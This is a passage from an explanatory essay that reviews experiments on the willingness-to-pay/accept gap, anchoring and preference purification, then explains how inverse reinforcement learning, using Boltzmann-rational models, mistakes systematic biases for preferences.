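Several years before the card experiment, Plott and the legal scholar Kathryn Zeiler tested whether misunderstanding could explain the endowment effect (*The Willingness to Pay–Willingness to Accept Gap*, 2005). Nobody had a theory of what confuses participants, so Plott and Zeiler combined the precautions that earlier experimenters had taken, including anonymity, training in the BDM procedure and practice for real money. Each participant priced 14 lotteries for practice and then a mug. Buyers' and sellers' prices for the mug no longer differed significantly.

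Using every precaution at once made the gap more likely to disappear but the result harder to interpret. The practice may have cleared up people's confusion, but it may also have taught them to treat a mug as one more thing to trade, which would have changed how they valued it.

The lottery results caused a long dispute. Isoni, Loomes and Sugden (2011) pointed out that Plott and Zeiler's unpublished data showed a persistent gap for lotteries, although participants had priced them under the same procedures as the mugs. They repeated the experiment and again found no gap for mugs and a clear gap for lotteries. If training in the procedure removes the gap by removing confusion, it isn't obvious why it should work for mugs but not for lotteries.

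Plott and Zeiler (2010) replied in *Endowment Effect Theory, Subject Misconceptions and Enhancement Effect Theory* that people had priced the lotteries to learn the procedure, so they had not yet had the training. Four of the lotteries paid a guaranteed sum, so they provided a check like the $2 card. In the experiment by Isoni and colleagues, about 23% of the prices for these were irrational, and 28% of participants gave an irrational price even for a guaranteed 20p. The figure in Plott and Zeiler's own experiment was 3.4%. They had corrected people's errors in person, while Isoni and colleagues had used computerised instructions.

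This is good evidence that many of the later participants didn't understand the procedure. Plott and Zeiler have less reason to find it suspicious that irrational prices fell to 3.6% once the lotteries became uncertain. For a sure 20p, they counted only two prices as rational for a seller. For a lottery paying either £1.50 or £3.50, they accepted any price in that range, so a confused person was much less likely to give a price that counted as irrational.

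In the larger lotteries run by Isoni and colleagues, 7.3% of selling prices were at or above the top prize and 1.8% were at or below the bottom one, compared with 3.8% and 14.0% of buying prices. Plott and Zeiler conjecture that people expect to win when they name a selling price and expect to lose when they name a buying price. If so, the gap between selling and buying prices comes from beliefs about the odds rather than from preferences. But these extreme prices made up only about 13% of the total, and Plott and Zeiler accept that an unusually strong dislike of losses might also produce some of them. For the other prices, nobody can separate beliefs from preferences.

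Plott and Zeiler's remaining argument is that most participants didn't show a stable attitude to risk. Across the larger lotteries, 53% of buyers in the later experiment and 64% of buyers in the original one sometimes bid above the average payoff and sometimes below it. Plott and Zeiler take this as a sign that the experimenters had lost control, and conclude that the data are unsuitable for testing a theory of preferences. But people with no settled preferences about lotteries would produce the same pattern. If an experimenter discards data for being inconsistent, the remaining data can't show whether people are consistent. This objection is close to Kahneman's complaint that Plott treats rationality as latent wherever behaviour fails to show it.

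The result for mugs has not always replicated either. In *The willingness to pay–willingness to accept gap*, Fehr, Hakimov and Kübler (2015) followed the same design and again found a gap for lotteries, but they still found one for mugs too. The gap for mugs remained even among people who made no choices that would be mistakes whatever their tastes, and the same was true of USB sticks.

*Game Form Misconceptions Do Not Explain the Endowment Effect* describes a more direct test, with 139 students in Zurich. The experimenters first had the students buy or sell a card worth exactly 8.50 Swiss francs. Each student saw a list of 21 prices, from 0 to 20 francs, and said whether they would trade at each one. They then had to work out what they would receive at each price, and earned a bonus if they got all 21 right on the first try. After that they did the same for a box of chocolates.

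The list made the task much easier. About 70% of the students traded the card correctly, compared with 17% of Cason and Plott's students, or 23% with a similar margin of error. The experimenters then picked out the 81 students who had traded the card correctly and calculated every payment, for both the card and the chocolates, correctly at the first attempt.

| Group | Average buying price for the chocolates (francs) | Average selling price for the chocolates (francs) |
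| --- | --- | --- |
| All students | 4.78 | 8.62 |
| Students who passed every check | 4.63 | 7.65 |
| Students who failed at least one | 5.00 | 9.91 |

The students who had failed a check asked for more when selling, so confusion may account for some of the overall gap. But a gap of about three francs remained among the students who had shown they understood. The experimenters had selected these students for trading the card correctly, so they necessarily had no noticeable gap for the card. The rules for the chocolates were the same.

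The experiment rules out one mistake as a full explanation, but the rest of the gap doesn't necessarily reflect a preference. The experimenters never told the students that the chocolates cost 17 francs in the shop, and a student may understand how a sale works without having much idea what a box of chocolates is worth to them. The experimenters say the gap could come from a dislike of losses, from misjudging the good's value or from something else.

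### Swapping without prices

An experiment can avoid mistakes about pricing by leaving out prices. In 1989, the economist Jack Knetsch gave 76 people a mug and offered to swap it for a candy bar, and 89% kept the mug. He gave another 87 people the candy bar first, and 90% kept that. If the starting item made no difference, about the same share of each group should have ended up with a mug, but the shares were 89% and 10%.

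In *Asymmetries in Exchange Behavior Incorrectly Interpreted as Evidence of Prospect Theory* (2005), Plott and Zeiler argue that the procedure produced this result too. For example, participants might have thought that the experimenter had chosen the mug for them and taken this as a hint that it was the better gift. When Plott and Zeiler changed several such details, people no longer favoured what they already had.

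Someone who keeps the mug because the experimenter seems to recommend it has drawn a sensible conclusion from limited evidence and hasn't misunderstood the rules. Their choice reflects what they believe about the mug as well as what they want. So the observer has to consider reasonable guesses about the situation as well as preferences and outright errors.

Observers can't identify a preference by its stability either. Chapman, Dean and colleagues (2017) found that a person's buying and selling prices are each fairly stable over time but poorly related to each other. They also found that the size of a person's endowment effect isn't related to how much that person dislikes losses, which counts against the leading explanation of the effect as a preference. A person can therefore give two stable but inconsistent answers about what something is worth, and an observer who asked for only one of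 the prices wouldn't notice the inconsistency.

### Asking people to look again

When the value of a good is unknown, an experimenter can still ask people whether they stand by their choices. Lichtenstein and Slovic did this informally when they pressed students about their preference reversals. Experimenters have since made the method systematic.

In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) first asked people which axioms they wanted their decisions to satisfy, and gave them an incentive to answer truthfully. The participants then chose between lotteries. When their choices broke an axiom they had selected, they could change the choices, or give up the axiom and keep the choices. Many wanted to follow the axioms and revised their choices to fit them.

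People might agree to any rule that sounds reasonable, so Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered control rules. Sixty percent of participants selected all six axioms, and 64.5% selected none of the controls. About a fifth selected all six axioms and at least one control, so some people may have been too agreeable. But participants who scored higher on a test of understanding were more likely to select independence and less likely to select the corresponding control, which suggests that comprehension played a part.

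The common-ratio effect shows what an observer can learn this way. Suppose someone takes the sure 3,000 in Kahneman and Tversky's first problem and the 20% chance of 4,000 in their second, and the experimenter then explains how the two problems are related. If the person switches to the 25% chance of 3,000, both choices fit a cautious preference. Giving up the sure 3,000 would make both fit a bolder one. The person might also decide that certainty matters to them for its own sake and reject the independence axiom. The observer couldn't have predicted from the original choices which response the person would give, and each response supports a different conclusion about what they want.

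Contradictions between choices can disappear through random error alone. Suppose someone truly prefers the safer gamble in both problems but independently answers each one wrongly 20% of the time. They contradict themselves whenever they get exactly one answer wrong, which happens 32% of the time. If the experimenter asked both questions again without comment, 68% of those contradictions would disappear. So an experimenter who shows people their contradictions and finds that two thirds disappear hasn't shown that reflection had any effect. The comparison should be with people who answer the same questions twice without being shown the conflict.

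Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2021), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, used a similar procedure to study retirement investing. They asked 596 Cornell students to make hypothetical investment choices, and described some of the choices in several ways that expected utility treats as equivalent. They then showed the students where their answers differed and let them reconsider. On average, the new choices were more consistent with almost all of the axioms. The exception involved a counterfactual reference point, roughly an outcome that didn't happen but that people compare with their own.

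This exception suggests that the students didn't just make all their answers agree once someone pointed out a difference. But greater consistency doesn't by itself make the new answers more accurate. In a 2022 summary of the work, Benjamin says the "key assumption" is that people's reasoned choices are closer to their real preferences than their first choices are. The experiment doesn't test this assumption.

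The way experimenters present a conflict may also affect what people decide. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) describes two main approaches. Nielsen and Rehbeck introduce the axioms in abstract terms before people choose, while Humphrey and Kruse confront people directly. The paper notes that both approaches involve some "education" or "preaching". People may find an abstract rule compelling before they see what it requires in a particular case, or think a violation is harmless because they haven't seen the rule.

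*The Effect of Framing on when Choices are Mistakes* describes an experiment that varies how clearly people can see which outcomes of two lotteries occur together. Suppose one roulette wheel decides both lotteries. A person who can see this may choose so as to avoid regretting their choice after a particular spin, and may stand by that choice even if it breaks an axiom. A person with a less clear display may break the same axiom by misreading the probabilities. The experimenters classify participants as mistaken if they revise their choices to comply with the axiom, so distinguishing the two cases depends on the participants' own verdicts.

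### Where neither test works

The experimenters had to know what the $2 card was worth to its owner. They could know this only because they had promised to redeem it and assumed that everyone wants more money. Outside the laboratory, the nearest equivalent is an option that is worse in every way, such as an insurance policy that costs more and never pays out more. Even then, the observer has to be sure that nothing else about the option appeals to the buyer. Someone who passes the card test has shown only that they understand the sale, and they may still misjudge how much they will enjoy the chocolates.

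Revision experiments work without a known value, but only if the person is available, understands the explanation and has made at least two conflicting choices. A patient who chooses surgery once may have misunderstood the risks without contradicting any other decision. The experiments also miss mistakes that a person makes consistently. A student who asks $3 for every $2 card, because they always expect to receive their own price, makes no conflicting choices for the experimenter to point out.

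Both tests fail when an observer has only a record of what people did. Suppose an old file of house sales shows that one owner refused every offer below £320,000, although similar houses sold for £300,000. The owner may have been attached to the house, overestimated the market or held out from a habit of haggling. If the owner were available, someone could show them the other sales and ask if they would still have refused. An observer with only the file, or a value-learning system trained on such records, has to assume one of these explanations before inferring how much the owner valued the house.

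## If inconsistency persists, is there a true preference to recover?

The possible explanations of the house owner's refusals all assume that the house was worth a definite amount to the owner. But the owner may have had no amount in mind until the first offer arrived. Some psychologists think that people often form their preferences only when someone asks. Economists who want to recover a preference anyway have tried removing the errors from people's choices, using only the choices that are consistent with each other, and asking people which of their choices reflects what they really want.

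### Prices that depend on a social security number

In *The Construction of Preference* (1995), Slovic argued, partly from preference reversals, that people often construct preferences while answering a question. Reversals alone can't establish this, because someone with a settled preference might still anchor on the prize when naming a price. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec looked for more direct evidence in *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003). They first asked people about an irrelevant price, then checked whether it affected the prices people named themselves.

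In their first experiment, 55 MBA students saw six products with an average shop price of about $70. Each student turned the last two digits of their social security number into a dollar price and said whether they would buy each product at that price. They then stated the most they would pay for each. A random draw decided whether a real sale would depend on the yes-or-no answer or on the stated maximum, using the BDM procedure for the latter.

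The digits are unrelated to how much anyone likes wine, but students with above-median numbers offered 57% to 107% more than those with below-median numbers, depending on the product. The table compares the fifth of students with the lowest numbers to the fifth with the highest.

| Product | Average offer, lowest numbers | Average offer, highest numbers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cordless trackball | $8.64 | $26.18 |
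| Cordless keyboard | $16.09 | $55.64 |
| Average wine | $8.64 | $27.91 |
| Rare wine | $11.73 | $37.55 |
| Design book | $12.82 | $30.00 |
| Belgian chocolates | $9.55 | $20.64 |

Yet more than 95% of the students valued the keyboard above the trackball, and the great majority valued the rare wine above the average one. Ariely and colleagues call this combination coherent arbitrariness, and illustrate it with a student whose number ends in 25. She might accept any price from $5 to $30 for the average wine. If she happens to say yes at $25, she must then value the rare wine at more than $25 to stay consistent. Someone who remembers all their earlier choices and keeps to them can satisfy transitivity even if the first choice was an accident.

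The students may not have known much about keyboards, so the later experiments used something people could sample in full, a high-pitched scream played through headphones. After hearing 30 seconds of it, some of the 132 participants said whether they would hypothetically listen again for 10 cents, and others answered the same question for 50 cents. Then, in nine rounds with real payments, they stated the least they would accept to hear 10, 30 or 60 seconds of it. The 10-cent group asked for 40 cents on average and the 50-cent group for 60 cents. Both groups raised their prices by similar proportions for longer sounds, and the gap between them didn't close over the nine rounds.

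Auctions didn't close the gap either. When groups of six to eight students bid against each other, the average bid to hear 60 seconds was 67 cents among those who had first considered 10 cents and $2.11 among those who had first considered $1. Bids within each market moved closer together, as they did in Tufano's vinegar markets, but bids in the two sets of markets did not converge.

Participants might have taken the first price as a hint about how unpleasant or risky the sound was. Ariely and colleagues tested this with 44 students, who heard three different sounds and considered a different price before each. Half considered 10, 50 and then 90 cents, and the rest the same prices in reverse. By the third sound, both groups had considered all three prices, so if the prices were only hints, the groups should have asked for similar amounts to hear it. But those who had started at 90 cents asked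 for 63 cents, compared with 45 cents for those who had started at 10.

Some of the students' judgements did not move with the anchor. In an experiment with sounds of up to ten minutes, students with high social security numbers asked for $5.76 on average and those with low numbers for $3.55. But when the students ranked the sound against ten other nuisances, such as missing a bus or having a blood test, their numbers made no significant difference. They may have known how annoying the sound was without knowing how to convert annoyance into dollars. Anchoring also affected answers given in seconds. In another experiment, people chose between the sound and a drink of vinegar and Gatorade. They would put up with 82 seconds of sound on average if the experimenters had first asked about one minute, and 162 seconds if they had first asked about three.

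The size of these effects is uncertain. Zacharias Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List repeated the experiment with the 10-cent and 50-cent questions and reported in 2014 that the effect was considerably smaller. Researchers also disagree about how long a constructed preference lasts. Ariely and colleagues think the first choice has a lasting influence, in which case a long and consistent record of choices may only repeat an arbitrary first one. Simon (2008) suggests instead that people construct preferences to serve the decision at hand, and so may construct a different preference next time.

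### Removing the errors

A person who gives an arbitrary price might give a better-founded one if they reasoned well. Preference purification means reconstructing what a person would have chosen without reasoning errors, and treating that as what they want. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler rely on this idea when they recommend "nudges", which steer people by changing how options are presented without removing any. They aim to make people better off by those people's own standards, and they count a decision as bad if the person would not have made it with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control.

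Han Bleichrodt, José Luis Pinto-Prades and Peter Wakker developed a numerical version in 2001. They imagine a physician who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient and has only the patient's inconsistent answers to an earlier survey. The physician fits prospect theory to the answers, which separates how much the patient values each outcome from how the patient distorts probabilities and overweights losses. The physician then removes these distortions and picks the treatment with the highest expected utility.

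Suppose the patient was indifferent between ten more years of life for certain and a gamble with an 80% chance of twenty years and a 20% chance of death. If the patient weighs probabilities correctly, ten years are worth 80% as much to them as twenty. If they treat an 80% chance as if it were 60%, ten years are worth only 60% as much. Now suppose the patient is unconscious, and an operation offers a 70% chance of twenty years and otherwise death. Without it, the patient will live ten years. The physician should not operate if they take the patient's earlier choice at face value, because 70% is less than 80%, but should if they correct for the misweighting, because 70% is more than 60%. Yet the patient would refuse if awake, since even an 80% chance of twenty years was only as good to them as ten certain years.

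The correction helps the patient only if the way they weigh probabilities is a mistake. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) argue in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* that nobody has shown this. Someone who has just read that an outcome has a 1% chance will say "1%" if asked how likely it is. They would be making an error if they were trying to calculate expected utility and used the wrong probability, but Infante and colleagues think it implausible that people choose by making this calculation.

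Even when people are clearly inconsistent, it may be impossible to say which choice is the mistake. In a 1990 experiment by Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler, students who already had a mug wanted a median of $7.12 to part with it, while students choosing between a mug and money valued the mug at $3.12. Both groups had the same options, to leave with a mug or with money. Infante and colleagues accept that this difference seems irrational, but we can't tell from it whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

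They argue that purification assumes an inner rational agent trapped in a psychological shell. The inner agent reasons perfectly and knows what it wants, while the shell supplies it with faulty information and carries out its decisions badly. Economists use psychology to explain the shell but don't explain how the agent comes to have coherent preferences. Kahneman made the same criticism of Plott in 1996.

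Infante and colleagues illustrate the problem with Joe, who chooses cream cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is displayed more prominently. They imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but also Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory and Gandhi's self-control. According to the purification approach, SuperReasoner's choices reveal what Joe really wants, so they can't depend on the display.

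But SuperReasoner's choices might also change with the display. He knows what the fruit would do for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. He may still have no reason to treat a given gain in health as worth more or less than a given amount of pleasure. If so, he will feel drawn to whichever dish is at the front, as Joe does, and he makes no error in reasoning by taking it.

A defender could answer that a fully rational person must rank every pair of options. SuperReasoner could meet this requirement by inventing a ranking, arbitrarily if necessary. But the cafeteria manager could not find out which ranking SuperReasoner would invent, and it would be odd to say that Joe had that ranking all along.

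The philosopher Daniel Hausman, who supports purification, gives a fuller account of the reasoning behind a preference. He defines preferring one thing to another as ranking it higher after considering everything one thinks is relevant to its value. If Joe accepts that the display is irrelevant to the food's value, he can't prefer cake only when it is at the front. This explains why preferences shouldn't depend on context. But Hausman doesn't claim that sound reasoning always produces a ranking, so his account allows for a SuperReasoner who has no preference between cake and fruit.

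Another possible defence identifies the inner agent with the slow, reflective thinking that psychologists call System 2. Infante and colleagues reply that System 2 evolved later than fast, automatic thinking and seems mainly to help with problems that automatic thinking can't solve. There is no obvious reason to expect it to produce a full set of preferences by itself.

Defenders can point out that some people do find and correct their inconsistencies, as many participants in revision experiments did. The statistician Leonard Savage, who set out axioms for expected utility, had this experience himself. He considered a version of Allais's problem that asks people to choose between:

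- $500,000 for certain, or a 10% chance of $2,500,000, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing
- an 11% chance of $500,000, or a 10% chance of $2,500,000

Savage first chose a certain $500,000 from one pair of gambles and a 10% chance of $2,500,000 from another, a combination that is inconsistent with maximizing expected utility. He then redescribed all the gambles as draws from the same 100 numbered tickets. Within each pair, 89 of the tickets paid the same whichever gamble he chose, so he asked himself whether, for the other 11, he would rather have $500,000 outright or a 10-in-11 chance of $2,500,000. He preferred the $500,000, so he changed his second choice to the 11% chance of $500,000 and felt that he had corrected an error.

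Infante and colleagues accept that Savage reached a consistent position he was willing to live with. But he did so by trusting his feelings about a third version of the problem, and they see no reason to think this leads to the uniquely correct answer. Someone who instead trusted their feelings about the second choice would have given up the certain $500,000. If people's answers after reflection depend on which version they consider last, reflection has the same weakness as a market in which final valuations depend on earlier prices.

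Purification is easier to defend when there is an objective ranking of the options, as there is for some energy tariffs but not for cake and fruit. Some energy suppliers sell exactly the same product under different tariffs, and customers often fail to choose the cheapest. Infante and colleagues agree that it is reasonable to call this a mistake, because nearly everyone would rather pay less for the same thing.

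Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker also argue on practical grounds that, although the existence of true underlying preferences is controversial, someone has to decide for the patient using "quick and dirty data". Infante and colleagues don't object to this if the physician claims only to be tidying the data to fit a useful model. They call this regularisation, and compare it to assigning one home address to people who have two or none. In the example above, a physician who regularises the data must defend expected utility as the right way to decide on someone else's behalf, and can't claim that the patient really wanted the operation.

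### Using only choices that agree

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, avoid the inner agent by taking guidance from choices without asking what lies behind them. They rank x above y if, in every admissible setting, the person never chooses y when x is available. A setting consists of the features of the situation that may affect the choice but aren't counted by the observer as part of the options, such as the order of food on a counter. It is admissible if the observer is willing to take guidance from choices made in it.

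In symbols, let C(X, d) be whatever the person is willing to choose from menu X in setting d. Then:

x P* y if y is not in C(X, d) for every admissible X and d where X contains both x and y

This relation never produces a cycle, as long as the person chooses something from every menu. If it ranked cake above fruit, fruit above yoghurt and yoghurt above cake for Joe, he could never choose anything from a menu of all three.

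However, the relation can leave options unranked. Suppose the cafeteria sells cake, fruit and yoghurt, and dishes sometimes run out, so an observer sees Joe choose from every combination. The observer first watches Joe choose with the cake at the front, then adds observations from other displays one display at a time.

| Display added | What Joe takes under this display | What the observer can still rank |
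| --- | --- | --- |
| Cake at the front | Cake if there is any, otherwise fruit, otherwise yoghurt | Cake above fruit, cake above yoghurt, fruit above yoghurt |
| Fruit at the front | Fruit if there is any, otherwise cake | Cake above yoghurt, fruit above yoghurt |
| Yoghurt at the front | Cake if there is any, otherwise yoghurt | Cake above yoghurt |
| Yoghurt at the front under a spotlight | Yoghurt if there is any | Nothing |

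Each new display gives the observer more data but leaves fewer pairs ranked. Bernheim and Rangel acknowledge that the relation may rank very few pairs when conflicts are severe, and they prove that it approaches the standard ranking as anomalies become small. It can also be informative when conflicts are moderate. Suppose one person values the mug at $3.12 when choosing and $7.12 when selling. The relation ranks $8 above the mug and the mug above $3, and leaves the mug and $5 unranked.

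An observer who wants a fuller ranking can exclude some settings. After the first two displays, Joe's choices between cake and fruit conflict. Excluding the days with fruit at the front would rank cake above fruit, and excluding the days with cake at the front would reverse the ranking. The preference attributed to Joe therefore depends on which days the observer chooses to exclude.

Bernheim and Rangel try to limit this discretion by excluding choices only when the person misunderstood the options, perhaps through inattention, faulty memory or bad forecasting. For example, suppose someone chooses one option after hearing a description, and a different one when part of the description is in writing. If the room was too dark to read in during the second choice, the observer should rely on the first. American visitors to Britain sometimes look left and step into traffic coming from the right,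 but this isn't evidence that they wanted to be hit.

This still requires a judgement about error, but a narrower one than purification does, because evidence about what the person noticed can help settle it. If Joe didn't see the fruit at the back of the counter, the observer has good reason to exclude that choice. If he saw it and still took the cake, the observer can exclude the choice only by claiming that the display distorted Joe's judgement, the kind of claim that Infante and colleagues reject.

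### Letting the person choose the context

Perhaps the person can say which of their choices to trust. Kahneman suggested this to Sugden in an email exchange in February 2015, which Sugden published in 2024. Sugden had sent him the critique of purification, expecting him to like it because of Kahneman's 1996 comment on Plott, but Kahneman replied that he disagreed with it.

Kahneman disagreed even though he didn't expect people to be consistent. Starmer and Sugden (2025), in *What Daniel Kahneman thought about economics*, explain that he thought people make most choices intuitively, guided by whatever comes to mind most easily in a given context. But he told Sugden that people also have preferences about the context in which they answer a question. They often feel that a choice expresses their "true self" better if they make it calmly, with time to think and a broad view of the problem. For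 example, someone who saves nothing may feel that their true self wants to save.

Kahneman's example was a lost theatre ticket. In one version, people imagine arriving at a theatre and finding that they have lost their ticket, and say whether they would buy another. In the other, they haven't yet bought a ticket but have lost cash equal to its price. People are less willing to buy after losing the ticket. Kahneman reported that when he and his colleagues asked about the ticket first, people often switched from not buying to buying when asked about the cash. When they asked about the cash first, people said they would buy in both cases. He concluded that people see the answer about cash as closer to what they really want.

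The difference between the two orders suggests that people weren't only trying to agree with their first answer, because then they would have kept to it in both. But Kahneman described this as an informal observation and gave no figures. People may also have favoured the answer about cash because it was easier to justify.

Kahneman also gave an example where people can't say which answer they prefer. A disease will kill 600 people unless the authorities act. One programme will save 200 people for certain, and the other has a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Most people choose the certain programme. If the question describes the same programmes by the number who will die, most choose the gamble. He said that people who saw that their answers conflicted were "dumbfounded", and neither answer seemed to them to express their true preferences better.

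Kahneman therefore didn't claim that the true self has complete or fully consistent preferences. He defended Sunstein and Thaler on the same grounds, telling Sugden that the critique attributed to them "a greater concern with consistency than we actually feel". In his view, a nudge can help people make the choice they endorse in a particular case, such as saving for retirement, even if they have no answer in other cases.

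Sugden replied that this still assumes a hidden preference wherever it offers guidance, because Joe has to favour one context over the others and favour the same one whenever someone asks. Kahneman thought this happens often enough to be useful. Sugden was more sceptical, but they agreed that the disagreement was largely empirical.

An experiment could test this. Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen found in 1998 that workers choosing a snack for the following week were more likely to pick an unhealthy one in the late afternoon, when most were probably hungrier, than after lunch. A researcher could show workers the choices they made at both times and ask which better reflects what they want, asking some after lunch and others in the late afternoon. If both groups favoured the after-lunch choice, that would support Kahneman. If each group favoured the choice made at its own time of day, the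 workers' judgments about their choices would also vary with the time of day, and asking for those judgments would not have resolved the inconsistency.

Bernheim and Rangel raise a problem that this experiment couldn't solve. Suppose that on Monday Joe picks fruit for Friday, but on Friday he wants cake. If we ask him before Friday which choice should count, his answer is also a choice made in advance, so it can't settle whether such choices deserve more weight than choices made on the spot. If he answers differently on Friday, asking him which answer to trust raises the same question again.

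Researchers could also count how often people are dumbfounded, and check whether people who start from different answers reach the same one after reflection. But no experiment can show that a rational person must rank every pair of options, or that an answer someone consistently endorses belongs to a true self. Sugden finds the idea of a true self problematic, and would rather judge policies by the opportunities they give people to choose, without asking what preferences lie behind their choices. This works for Joe, who can pick his own lunch, but the physician still has to decide whether to operate on the unconscious patient.

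## How does inverse reinforcement learning treat someone who chooses badly?

Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) write the behavioural model, the assumed link between what people want and what they choose, as a formula. They usually use one in which people tend to pick what is best for them and make mistakes at random. If people make the same mistake consistently, an observer who uses this formula will take it for a preference.

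Researchers have tried to avoid this by describing particular biases in the formula, by having someone rank a person's attempts, and by comparing people with different levels of skill. Each method can work but needs information that the choices don't supply.

### States, actions and policies

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. Programmers describe the task as a set of states, the actions available in each state, the probability that an action leads to each possible next state, and a reward function that scores what happens. A policy specifies what the agent does in each state, or how likely it is to take each action. For someone at work around noon, the states might include "at the desk" and "at the lunch counter", and a policy might be to go from the desk to the counter and, once there, take salad three times in ten.

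The agent's total reward is:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward now, r₁ is the reward one step later, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected total. The value of an action is the expected total if the agent takes that action now and acts optimally afterwards, so the value of walking to the counter includes the reward from the meal.

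IRL runs this process backwards. The observer sees the policy, or examples of it, and looks for the reward function. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell formalised the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). They assumed the observed behaviour was optimal and worked out the full set of reward functions that would make it so. Economists make the same assumption when they treat a person's choices as their preferences.

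An alternative to IRL is behaviour cloning, which trains a machine to copy what people do without inferring why they do it. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) presents IRL as the approach that generalises better. When a road is closed, a car that has only copied a commuter's turns has no example to follow, but a car that has learned that the commuter wants to reach the station can look for another route.

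### Even a perfect chooser is ambiguous

Suppose the observer is right that the person never makes a mistake. Many reward functions will still fit everything the person does.

One reward function that fits any behaviour gives zero to every outcome, because every policy is then optimal, including the one the observer saw. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) describes an assumption that helps, that the person takes each of their optimal actions at least some of the time. Someone who always takes the cake and never the salad must then think the salad worse, so the zero reward no longer fits. But the assumption can fail, since people with two equally good routes to work often use only one.

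Multiplying all the rewards by the same positive number also leaves the best policy unchanged. If a person always takes cake over salad, cake may be worth slightly more to them or a hundred times more.

A less obvious change adds rewards that later cancel. Choose any number Φ(s) for each state s, and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. For example, let γ be 0.9, and set Φ to 5 for a park on the way to the office and to zero everywhere else. Entering the park adds 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. Leaving it one step later subtracts 5, which discounting reduces to 4.5. Walking through the park therefore adds nothing to the total, and the best route stays the same. An observer who sees someone walk through the park can't tell whether that person enjoys arriving there and dislikes leaving, or doesn't care about the park.

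Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that under the standard behavioural models this ambiguity does no harm if a machine uses the reward in the setting where it learned it. This isn't guaranteed in a new setting. Suppose a walker takes a shortcut that floods half the time instead of a dry road worth 5. The shortcut might be worth 10 when dry and 2 when flooded, or 6 either way. Its average value is 6 in both cases, so the walker behaves the same. If the shortcut starts to flood nine times in ten, its average falls to 2.8 in the first case and stays at 6 in the second. A machine acting for the walker now needs to know which case is true, but the old walks contain no evidence about it.

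Older IRL methods use an additional criterion to pick one reward function from the many that fit the observed behavior. Poiani, Curti and colleagues (2024), in *Sub-optimal Experts mitigate Ambiguity in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, follow a newer approach in which researchers consider all the reward functions that fit and try to narrow the set.

### Boltzmann rationality

Assuming optimality also leads to odd conclusions about ordinary people. Suppose someone at a lunch counter takes cake over salad 70% of the time. An optimal chooser would mix the two only if they valued them equally, so an observer who assumes optimality must conclude that this person is indifferent. The same conclusion would follow if the person took cake 99% of the time.

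Most IRL researchers therefore allow for error, often by assuming Boltzmann rationality. The probability of an action is proportional to the exponential of β times its value:

P(a) = exp(β × Q(a)) / Σ exp(β × Q(a′))

Q(a) is the value of action a, and the sum in the denominator runs over all available actions. The number β sets how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows they come closer to never making a mistake. The table shows how often they would take cake if it were worth 0.85 more than salad.

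| β | Chance of taking cake |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 60% |
| 1 | 70% |
| 2 | 84% |
| 5 | 99% |

To go from choices to rewards, the observer takes the logarithm of the odds. With two options, the formula becomes:

ln(P(cake)/P(salad)) = β × (value of cake − value of salad)

The left side is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. If β is 1, cake is worth 0.85 more than salad, and if β is 2, it is worth 0.42 more. The choices determine the product of β and the difference in value, but not either one separately, so researchers often set β to a constant and measure rewards on the resulting scale.

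In 2007 Ramachandran and Amir used a model of this kind to assign each possible reward function a probability, based on the observer's prior beliefs and an expert's actions. Skalse and Abate describe another common model, maximum causal entropy, in which people get as much reward as they can while behaving as randomly as possible. They suggest that this roughly captures why someone who makes mistakes might take a direct train instead of a slightly faster route with several connections they could miss.

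Random errors help the observer if they are more common when the options are close in value, because their frequency then shows how much better one option is for the person. Perfect choices would show only which option is better. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) finds a similar benefit in decisions made under uncertainty. For example, a doctor might treat patients whenever the chance of disease is above 20%, which is the right threshold if missing a case is four times as bad as treating a healthy person. An observer can't find this threshold from decisions about patients with a 1% or 99% chance of disease, but can narrow it down by seeing what the doctor does at 15% and 25%. The paper proves that, in suitably uncertain problems, an observer can identify such a trade-off exactly even if the person isn't an optimal decision-maker.

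### What happens to a systematic mistake

Now suppose the person at the counter feels a pull towards whatever they can enjoy immediately, and this pull adds 1.5 to the log-odds of taking cake. They still take cake 70% of the time, but the equation changes:

0.85 = (value of cake − value of salad) + 1.5

The difference in value is now −0.65, so salad is worth 0.65 more than cake. Without the pull, the same person would take salad about 66% of the time.

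The observer can't tell which explanation is right by watching more lunches at the same counter, because both predict exactly 70%. Under the model with no pull, the margin of error on the estimate of 0.85 is about 0.43 either way after 100 lunches and about 0.04 after 10,000. More lunches average out random error but not the pull, so an observer using this model becomes more and more certain that the person prefers cake.

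In the Boltzmann model, a person never takes the worse of two options more than half the time, whatever positive number the observer chooses for β. Echenique and Tserenjigmid's strict test for the common-ratio effect relied on much the same property, but it compared the majority choices in two problems, and an observer who sees only the lunch counter has the majority choice in just one.

### Is this the discovered-preferences hypothesis in another form?

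Both the discovered-preferences hypothesis and the Boltzmann model assume that a coherent preference lies behind imperfect choices. The Boltzmann model also implies that people choose better when more is at stake, as Smith and Walker argued. If the difference in value between cake and salad became four times as large, the person without the pull would take cake 97% of the time instead of 70%. Smith and Walker attributed such improvements to extra effort, whereas in the Boltzmann model they follow from the formula.

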